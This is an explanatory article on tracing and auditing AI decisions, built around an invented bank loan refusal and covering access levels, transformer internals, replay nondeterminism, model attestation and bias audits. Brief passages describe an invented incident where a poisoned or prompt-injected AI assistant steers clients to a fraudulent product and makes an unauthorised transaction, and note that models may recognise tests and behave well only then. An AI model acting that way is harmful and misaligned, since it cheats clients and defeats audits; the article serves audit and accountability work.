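# Tracing an AI System's Output to Its Causes: Black-Box and White-Box Audits, and Why Large Models Resist Tracing

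## What it means to trace and audit an AI system

Tracing an AI system's output means explaining how a particular input led to it, through steps that can each be checked. Auditing the system means examining it, and often the organisation behind it, against standards or its maker's claims. People turn to both when an output has consequences for someone, such as when a borrower wants to know why a bank turned her down or a court wants to know what a risk score is based on. Programs made of written rules are fairly easy to trace. Large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be traced only in part. Training sets billions of numbers inside them, and nobody chose those numbers or recorded what each one does.

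### One refusal, three systems

Suppose a bank refuses a loan (all the figures that follow are invented). The applicant earns €3,000 a month and pays €1,350 a month on existing debts. She missed no payment in the past year, has held her job for 20 months and wants to borrow €12,000. The bank decides with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, which has five rules:

1. Is monthly income at least €2,000? If no, refuse. If yes, go to rule 2.
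2. Did the applicant miss a payment in the past 12 months? If yes, go to rule 3. If no, go to rule 4.
3. Is the loan under €5,000? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.
4. Do debt payments exceed 40% of income? If yes, go to rule 5. If no, approve.
5. Has the applicant held the current job for at least 36 months? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

Her income satisfies rule 1, and her clean payment record sends the application from rule 2 to rule 4. Her debts take 1,350 / 3,000 = 45% of her income, which is over the limit, so rule 5 applies. That rule requires 36 months and she has only 20, so the bank refuses. These steps are the complete trace, and anyone can repeat them by hand.

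It counts as a full trace because every step is written out and has a meaning. A loan officer knows what a debt ratio is and can argue about whether 40% is a sensible limit. An auditor can also change any step and see what follows. Reversing the result of rule 4 or rule 5 turns the refusal into an approval. The refusal stands if the result of rule 1 or rule 2 is reversed, since a low income leads straight to refusal and a missed payment leads to rule 3, where €12,000 is too much. So of the steps in the path, the refusal depended only on the debt ratio and the time in the job.

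An auditor can also find a flaw by reading the tree's five lines of text. If she asked for only €4,000, the bank would still refuse her, but it would approve a second applicant with the same figures and a missed payment, because rule 3 approves small loans.

Suppose the bank replaces the tree with a language model. A clerk pastes the application and the bank's lending policy into a prompt, and the model returns the word "Refuse". If the auditor can reach the model only through an interface, they can see the prompt and the answer but not the steps in between. They can still lower the debt figure, resend the application and see whether the answer changes, which is evidence about what the answer depends on.

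A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input into output. An auditor who has them can run the model, record every intermediate number it computes for a given input (its activations), and overwrite any of them, much as with the tree. But the auditor still doesn't know what the numbers mean, because nothing in the weights file is labelled "debt ratio". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal study of AI in government, argues that the "reasons" for such a model's decision exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activations that people cannot at present interpret.

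### Records, causes and checks

Traceability is the degree to which someone can produce a trace, and people use the word in two different senses. Record traceability covers which figures went in, which version of the system ran, and what came out. Causal traceability covers why those figures led to that result.

Standards bodies and writers on accountability mostly think of tracing in terms of records. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for software development, defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between entities, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes this definition and distinguishes how such entities relate from whether anything justifies them. For AI systems, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct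 which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Singh, Cobbe and Norval, whose work *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) takes up, want a broader record. Their "decision provenance" follows data across every component and organisation that a decision passes through, which for the loan would include the credit bureau that supplied the payment history.

Either achievement is possible without the other. If the bank keeps its tree but loses the application form, it still knows how the rules work but can't tell whether a clerk typed 20 months instead of 200. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses such errors in COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors as input. Rudin calculates that at an error rate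 of 1% per factor, more than half of all questionnaires would contain at least one typing error, and such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions. With the language model, the explanation tends to be missing instead. The bank may have the exact prompt, model version and answer, and still not know why the prompt led to that answer.

Auditability is the degree to which someone independent of the developer can check claims about a system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, the availability of information about the system, and from explainability, whether people can understand how the system decides. The paper includes traceability of data and decisions as one part of auditability, but says a system can be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable".

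In the loan example, a bank that keeps its five rules as a trade secret has a fully traceable system that no outsider can audit. A rival bank might let a university team test its language model on ten thousand made-up applications and read its complaints files. The team could then check a claim such as "we do not refuse older applicants more often", even though nobody could trace any individual refusal to its causes.

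People can mistake a statistical finding for a causal one. Verma and colleagues cite the audit of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica as having revealed systemic racial bias, but Rudin disputes what ProPublica inferred about the mechanism. ProPublica fitted its own simple model to COMPAS's scores, and that model used race. However, age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a fitted model can use race even if COMPAS does not. Rudin's objection undermines only the conclusion about how COMPAS arrives at its scores, and does not affect any difference in outcomes between groups.

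Researchers use "audit" and related terms in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "auditability" for the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an AI agent decided and did, which is close to record traceability. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reserves "auditing" for scrutiny before a system goes into use and calls an investigation after an incident "forensics". Under that distinction, asking why the bank refused this applicant is forensics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that covers scrutiny both before use and after an incident. It defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims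 to give assurance about them.

An organisation's own staff can audit its AI system, but according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not find such internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### What the auditor may touch

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by the access that the auditor has. They borrow three of their terms from software testing and computer security:

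- Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, commonly the probabilities that the model assigned to its output words. There are, as they put it, many shades of grey.
- White-box access is full access to the model. The auditor can read and alter weights and activations, compute gradients (how far the output would shift if one nudged each internal number) and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.
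- Outside-the-box access, a term of their own, covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment, the developer's internal test results.

Outside-the-box access does not depend on how much access an auditor has to the model itself. An auditor with every weight of the bank's model still cannot inspect the examples its developer trained it on. Another auditor may have the documents but no way to query the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. This allows the same attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning as full access, with a lower risk of theft.

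How much the stronger forms of access help auditors is an empirical question. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the weakest form, as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited.

Other authors define these categories differently enough to mislead readers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write from the viewpoint of investigators who arrive after something has gone wrong. Their grey-box access covers a running system's logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool-call records, but not the model's internals. Their typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model, as the bank does. They and Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it outside the box. Brundage and colleagues' grey-box category includes samples of internal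 logs, internal values and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

A developer's statement that "auditors had grey-box access" could therefore mean that they saw word probabilities or that they saw six months of logs. In the refused applicant's case, the probabilities might show that "Refuse" narrowly beat "Approve", while the logs might show that someone entered her debt payments as €13,500. Because the logs bear on what happened and the internal values bear on why, it is safer to keep them apart and to call the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls "deployment records". Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their own categories idealised and point out that in practice an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the operator's standing instructions to the model.

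### Two meanings of "white-box"

The term "white-box" is also ambiguous, because its opposite is. Rudin observes that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. Similarly, some people call a model white-box when the auditor can see its internals, while others mean that the model is simple enough for a person to read.

The bank's secret tree is simple but hidden. An open-weight language model is the opposite: its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, but no one can read the model the way they could read the tree's five rules. It is white-box only in the sense of access. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, as a reason to value models with few parts, and the tree is within that limit.

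People easily confuse the two senses in policy discussions. "White-box access" to a large model gives an auditor material from which someone might, with a lot of work, extract an explanation, but a promise of such access sounds like a promise of the explanation itself.

### How a language model computes its answer

Judging what an auditor can do with that material requires some understanding of it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard account of the transformer, the design these models use.

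The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A figure like "1,350" may take several tokens. The software then looks up each token in a table that has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each row holds a vector, which is a list of numbers whose length varies by model. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), uses 4,096 numbers per token.

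These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon. At every position in the text, each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector already there. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}, \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

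Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes weightings for the current position and all earlier ones. The weightings add up to 1. They are activations, computed afresh for every input, and are distinct from the model's weights. The head takes the weighted mix of the vectors at those positions, transforms it with a fixed matrix and adds the result to the current vector. In the loan prompt, the verdict comes after the last token, and the applicant's debt payments appear much earlier. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that the other kind of block works on the current position alone. The debt figure can therefore affect the verdict only through attention.

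That other block is the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Ferrando and colleagues relay a useful picture in which each neuron is a pattern detector with a fixed vector attached. The more strongly the pattern is present, the more of that vector is added to the sum.

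After the final layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because every block works by addition, this score splits into separate contributions, one from the original token vector and one from each head and each MLP (setting aside a rescaling step). An auditor with white-box access can therefore list how much each component contributed to the score for "Refuse". But the list shows only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may add almost nothing to the score directly and still affect it a great deal, because everything in layers 4 to 32 works on a sum that includes its output.

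A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If "Refuse" scores 2 and "Approve" scores 1, and all other tokens score too low to count, the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. One computation from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text, so anything the model writes before its verdict becomes part of the input used to produce the verdict.

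Software can be set to always pick the most probable token, but it commonly samples, meaning it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. With the scores above, the same model would approve the same application about one time in four. So when the auditor resends the application and gets "Approve", that alone does not show that anyone altered the model or misreported the first answer. To tell these possibilities apart, the auditor needs a record of the model version, the sampling settings and the random draw.

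## Reconstructing one past decision from records

The model version, the sampling settings and the random draw are only the beginning of what the bank would have to keep. To rerun the refusal, an investigator needs everything that entered the model's arithmetic and everything that determined which arithmetic ran:

- The exact model version, including any fine-tuning by the bank. A product name is not enough, because a provider can change the model behind it.
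- The full context, meaning all the text the model received. Besides the application, this covers the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator, which the applicant never sees) and any passages that the software retrieved from a store of documents.
- The sampling settings and the seed, the number from which the software derives its random draws.
- Tool results. If the model looked up a credit score while it worked, the investigator needs the score it got that day, since the same lookup may return another one now.
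- The routing, which is the choice of model and server that handled the request.

Many companies keep these items in separate, unconnected places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The reviewers need to know which version and prompt template the chatbot was using for that group of customers at the time, and who had approved the release. In many real deployments, they would have to search through experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes a single tamper-evident ledger that records technical events, approvals and waivers in chronological order.

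### What disappears first

Some of this evidence lasts for years and some for less than a second. Investigators of ordinary computers follow an "order of volatility", which tells them to copy the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems, from the most fleeting layer to the most stable:

1. Accelerator memory, which holds the activations on the graphics processor (GPU). The next computation may overwrite them before the request has even finished.
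2. The assembled context window, the full text that the model received. Unless the software saves it, it usually vanishes with the request.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which survive only if someone was already capturing them.
4. The working memory of the host computer, including the state of the software that serves the model.
5. Serving logs: requests, responses and routing decisions. These are usually easy to recover if logging was switched on.
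6. The document store, which persists but changes whenever someone adds, removes or re-indexes a document.
7. Saved records of an AI agent's actions, and the agent's accumulated memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data, and the history of how the developer turned it into a model.

The first few layers exist after the event only if somebody arranged beforehand to keep them. The last two are stable, but they usually stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the harmed party to get. The loan applicant is an extreme case because she has only a letter of refusal.

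### Three investigations of one incident

The same paper uses an invented incident as an example throughout. A regulated financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a document store, the clients' histories and a tool that executes transactions after policy checks. Over several weeks, the assistant starts to steer clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the store, an attacker's instructions hidden in the input, a model update or a weak check on the tool.

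The provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data. It traces the steering to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The advisory firm has only its deployment records. It finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured, so it can explain what happened on its side with medium confidence. The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It studies an imitation of the model and can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but it can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in the input, so its confidence is low. It later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

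These grades are illustrations, since nobody has yet evaluated the procedure on a body of real investigations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that the provider's techniques give indications rather than automatic proof, and that others may find them hard to reproduce. The "high" grade therefore calls for some caution. The provider has the most evidence but also a stake in the answer, and the regulator cannot check the finding without similar access.

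### Why an exact rerun can give a different answer

Even if the bank kept everything on the list, it might still fail to reproduce the refusal. On ordinary servers, the same prompt sometimes produces different answers even at "temperature zero", the setting that turns off random sampling and should make answers repeatable.

The trouble starts with rounding. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. In the common 64-bit format:

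$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and the excess carries into the final result. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.5, with no excess. A language model adds thousands of products to get a single number, often in a 16-bit format with far fewer digits, so it has many more chances to produce such differences.

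This alone would not make the result unpredictable, because a computer that always added in the same order would always make the same rounding errors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the unpredictability to batching. It rejects, for these computations, the popular explanation that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication gave identical results when repeated 1,000 times on the same GPU.

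To keep the GPU busy, a server usually groups requests from different users into a batch and computes them together. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. The server might therefore add the applicant's numbers as (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 on a busy afternoon and as 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) at night. The number of other users can affect how her sums round, although their text does not enter her calculation.

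A difference in the last digit changes which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost the same score, but once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

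The effect on short, definite answers is much smaller. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). In *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), a change in the batch altered 2 of 188 commands that a model wrote for other software. *BlockLock* also found an exception to the batching explanation. On one type of GPU, a model produced different texts from the same prompt even when it ran alone. Disabling one component of the attention software stopped this. In one instance, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put another token ahead.

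A failed replay is therefore weak evidence of tampering, because rounding differences alone can change the output. They can do so at only one point when the model gives a one-word verdict, as the bank's does, but at hundreds of points when a model writes a page first.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant GPU programs to add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" programs, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

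Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely with the set-up. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, which develops a popular serving program, reports an average slowdown of 34% and adds a seed for each request so that replay also works above temperature zero. On a shared server, one request can slow all the others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test of 11 simultaneous requests in which a single request that needed determinism cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two common serving programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Their own system, which fixes in advance the few choices that depend on the batch, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. If others confirm that figure, speed will no longer be a strong reason to avoid deterministic inference.

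None of this helps with a decision already made on an ordinary server. Rerunning the application in a deterministic mode gives a stable answer, but not necessarily the one the applicant received. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same set of requests produces the same outputs on the same hardware and software, so an investigator could in principle reproduce the decision by rebuilding the original batch. To make that possible, the bank would have to store every request that shared the GPU with hers, including other people's loan applications.

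### Proving which model ran

The rerun described so far depends on the investigator having the right model. If an outside provider hosts the model, the bank has to trust the provider that it is the right one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", which is a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed output and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it.

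Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had published, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). A customer can run this kind of test without the provider's help, but needs the original weights for comparison, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out. For a closed model, customers can only compare the service's output with samples they collected earlier. A test run today also can't establish which model refused a loan in March.

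Hashes are the simplest ingredient of an attestation. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If the provider publishes the hash of its weights in March, an auditor who receives a weights file in October can check that it is the same file. But the match does not show that this file produced the refusal. *AEX* (2026) proposes adding signed records to existing model services, using hashes and digital signatures to bind a particular request to a particular output. A provider that has signed such a record cannot later change its account undetected. It can still sign a false record, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

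Special hardware can sign a statement about the software it ran, but anyone relying on that statement must trust the chip's manufacturer. With *TOPLOC*, the provider instead stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker who has the model recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding differences. In TOPLOC's own tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Song notes that the customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden prompt that this check requires. An auditor with white-box access might have both, so the method is an option for audits that requires little storage.

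Cryptographic proofs of inference are meant to let an auditor verify an output without trusting the provider or having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. When it sends a reply, it includes a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this prompt. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the whole computation. If the proof is also "zero-knowledge", the checker learns nothing about the weights.

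Until recently such proofs worked only for fairly small models. The earlier system zkLLM handled up to 13 billion parameters (weights), and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed it on a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for mid-sized open-weight models.

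| System | Model size | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides weights | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes | Help Net Security |

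These speeds are a large advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's report cites a previous system that needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model. The proofs still take far more computing time than ordinary use. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard server, and Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which a bank could afford for a disputed loan, even if it could not for every chat message.

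The more serious obstacle is that these two systems prove the calculations of a different version of the model. This version uses whole numbers to avoid rounding, and it does not always choose the same tokens as the original. Solberg's whole-number model agrees with the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary server matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. So a bank that wants exact proofs has to serve the whole-number version from the start.

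Each system also has more specific limits. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which a loan application plus a lending policy could easily exceed. By default, each of its proofs covers only one token of the reply. Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply and the random draws, but about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Song's alternative leaves the provider's ordinary server unchanged and checks random samples of its computation. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. The full set of checks has so far run on a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

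### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping for high-risk AI systems, including those that judge people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarize it, the records must be good enough to identify risky situations and reconstruct how the system functioned. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

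These articles give investigators a better chance of finding evidence in the serving logs, the fifth layer of the order of volatility. They do not ensure that investigators can tell which model ran. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the Act points toward version attestation but does not define it as a concrete mechanism.

The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

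### The limit of a perfect replay

Suppose the bank has done more than any law requires. It kept the full context and the seed, ran a deterministic server and can prove which weights it used. It reruns the application and gets "Refuse" again, with every intermediate number identical to the original. The bank now knows what happened, and it can show that nobody swapped the model or edited the prompt.

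Rerunning the decision tree would also have explained the refusal, but rerunning the language model only reproduces the same unlabelled numbers. Even after a thousand identical refusals, the bank would not know whether the debt ratio, the 20 months in the job or the applicant's surname was responsible.

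## What an auditor can learn by querying from outside

To find out whether the surname caused the refusal, an auditor with black-box access has to resubmit the application with only the surname changed. If the answer changes to "Approve", the surname made the difference, because nothing else differed. This controlled experiment on the whole system can establish a cause without the auditor looking inside.

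If the model samples its answers, a single "Approve" could be due to chance, so the auditor has to send each version many times and compare the approval rates. If the original gets 27 approvals out of 100 and the version with the new surname gets 60, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. With sampling turned off, one query per version is usually enough, though rounding differences can still change the answer in a close case.

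Human decision-makers are harder to test by querying than AI systems are. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that to audit a firm's recruiters, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and have them judge a set of applications, and they could easily hide their real preferences.

### Matched applications

In a correspondence experiment, researchers who study discrimination send out applications that differ only in a detail that suggests race or gender, usually the name. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used this method on language models that assessed applicants for teaching jobs, and found moderate race and gender disparities.

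A much larger experiment shows how the statistics work. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. Within each pair, only the name differed. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer reveal nothing about the effect of the name, so the test uses only those in which the answers differ. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the candidate with a typically White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names had no effect, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far they are from that:

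$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953 - 443| - 1)^2}{953 + 443} \approx 186$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the names almost certainly affected the answers.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran the same kind of test on mortgages. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, assessed 1,500 pairs of applications and approved 27.27% of those with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name, which gives a test statistic of about 0.05. The test therefore found no disparity, although 1,500 pairs are too few to rule out a gap of half a percentage point.

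Such results apply to the version and prompt that the auditor tested. Of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), language models set interest rates for mortgage applicants whose stated race varied. The racial gap in rates was generally smaller when the prompt gave more of the applicant's financial details, so an audit whose prompts include few such details could overstate the disparity among real customers.

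An auditor can measure group disparities with black-box access because they appear in the model's outputs. The auditor needs many decisions but no account of how the model reached them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report that more queries and computing power improved estimates of these disparities more than deeper access to the model did. If an auditor can make only a limited number of queries, a method like the one in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) can estimate group fairness with the help of a stand-in model.

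### Two models that agree on every case

Different mechanisms can produce the same disparity, and an auditor testing from outside may not be able to tell them apart. Suppose another bank's model follows one of two rules, and the auditor does not know which. The "income model" approves anyone who earns at least €2,500 a month. The "postcode model" approves anyone who lives in the north of the city.

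The auditor tries 1,000 past applications. In this city every applicant from the north earns at least €2,500 and every applicant from the south earns less, so the two models would give the same answer in all 1,000 cases. Another 10,000 applications from the same city would not help. To separate the models, the auditor needs an applicant who breaks the pattern:

| Application | Income model | Postcode model |
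|---|---|---|
| North, €3,200 | Approve | Approve |
| South, €1,800 | Refuse | Refuse |
| North, €1,800 | Refuse | Approve |
| South, €3,200 | Approve | Refuse |

No past applicant matches either of the bottom two rows, so the auditor has to invent one, for example by giving a northern applicant with €3,200 a southern postcode and changing nothing else. But an auditor is unlikely to think of that query unless they already suspect that the postcode might matter.

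If the form is short, the auditor can change every field in turn instead of guessing which ones matter. But this can miss fields that affect the decision. For example, a model might approve anyone who earns at least €2,500 *or* lives in the north. A northern applicant who earns €3,200 would still be approved if the auditor lowered only the income or changed only the postcode to a southern one, so both fields look irrelevant until they are changed together. Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical, since a form with just 20 yes-or-no fields allows 1,048,576 different applications. A prompt for a language model may also include free text. The model could be reacting to a spelling mistake or the tone of a cover letter, and nobody can list every such feature in advance.

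The mechanism does not matter for some questions, such as how many southern applicants the bank turned down last year, because both models give the same correct answer. It matters when circumstances change. If well-paid people move to the south, only the postcode model will reject them.

Tripathy and Buckmann found a similar problem in the model that had treated both groups of mortgage applicants alike. Its activations still contained information about race, which could affect its decisions. A different system prompt or a small amount of additional training was enough to produce a disparity. The results from the matched applications were accurate for the model as tested, but they would have poorly predicted its behavior after a minor change.

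### How much a clean test proves

Rare faults are hard to find by querying, for a simple statistical reason. Suppose a model mishandles a proportion *p* of applications. The chance that *n* independent queries all miss the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 queries:

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

An auditor who gets 3,000 faultless answers can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects no more than about 0.1% of applications. At a bank that handles 200,000 applications a year, a 0.1% fault rate would still mean 200 wrong decisions a year. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general formula for the number of queries needed. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million queries, an auditor needs about three million queries, and for a 99% chance, about 4.6 million.

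The queries have to be independent. An auditor learns much less from 3,000 queries made by putting 100 different surnames on each of 30 applications than from 3,000 separate applications. Gao and colleagues built four pairs of candidates for each job posting, so they treated each posting as a single unit when they calculated the uncertainty.

The bound also covers only inputs like those the auditor sampled. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that testers rarely drove in snow. For an owner in a snowy region, a fault that almost never appeared in the tests could appear on nearly every trip. The same preprint calculates how badly this can mislead an auditor who draws test cases at random and uses them to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Suppose that failures happen only in the presence of some trigger, such as snow, and that the trigger occurs in a fraction ε of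 test cases and a fraction δ of real ones. After *m* tests, any method of estimation has, for some possible system, an average error of at least

$$\frac{\delta}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

if every triggered case fails and no other case does. With a trigger in one test case in 10,000 but in half of real cases, 1,000 tests leave an error of at least 11 percentage points. That is a worst case, and it assumes that the auditor doesn't know what the trigger is. Someone who knows that the car will be sold in Norway can test it in snow.

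Auditors can also search for faults instead of sampling at random. This often works better, since one odd answer may suggest where to look next, but if the search finds nothing, the 3/*n* bound does not apply. Srivastava also describes triggers scattered so that no answer gives any hint about the others. In that case, a series of *m* queries, however well chosen, has at most an *m*ε chance of finding a trigger. For 3,000 queries and a trigger on one input in 100,000, that is 3%.

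*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This seems too strong. Apart from randomness, it is true when the same input is sent to the same system, but test prompts are seldom identical to real ones. Srivastava cites evidence that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and such a model could behave well only during tests.

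### The same symptom from different faults

Suppose the auditor does find a fault. Matched applications show that the bank's language model refuses anyone from a certain postcode. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The bank fine-tuned the model on old decisions, and the model learned the pattern from them.
- The system prompt contains an instruction to refuse applicants from that postcode.
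- The software retrieves an outdated lending policy that excludes the postcode, and adds it to every prompt.

In each case, the auditor sends the same application and gets back "Refuse". The experiments show that the postcode caused the refusal. But they vary only the application and leave the weights, the system prompt and the retrieved policy unchanged, so they can't show which part of the system reacted to the postcode.

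Casper and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of black-box audits. Engineers normally find a fault by testing components separately, but an auditor with only black-box access cannot even separate the model from a filter on its inputs or outputs. This makes the fault harder to repair. The usual remedy after a black-box audit is to train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may not correct the underlying problem. If the outdated policy caused the refusals, replacing that document would be enough, whereas such training might teach the model to disregard the bank's policies in general.

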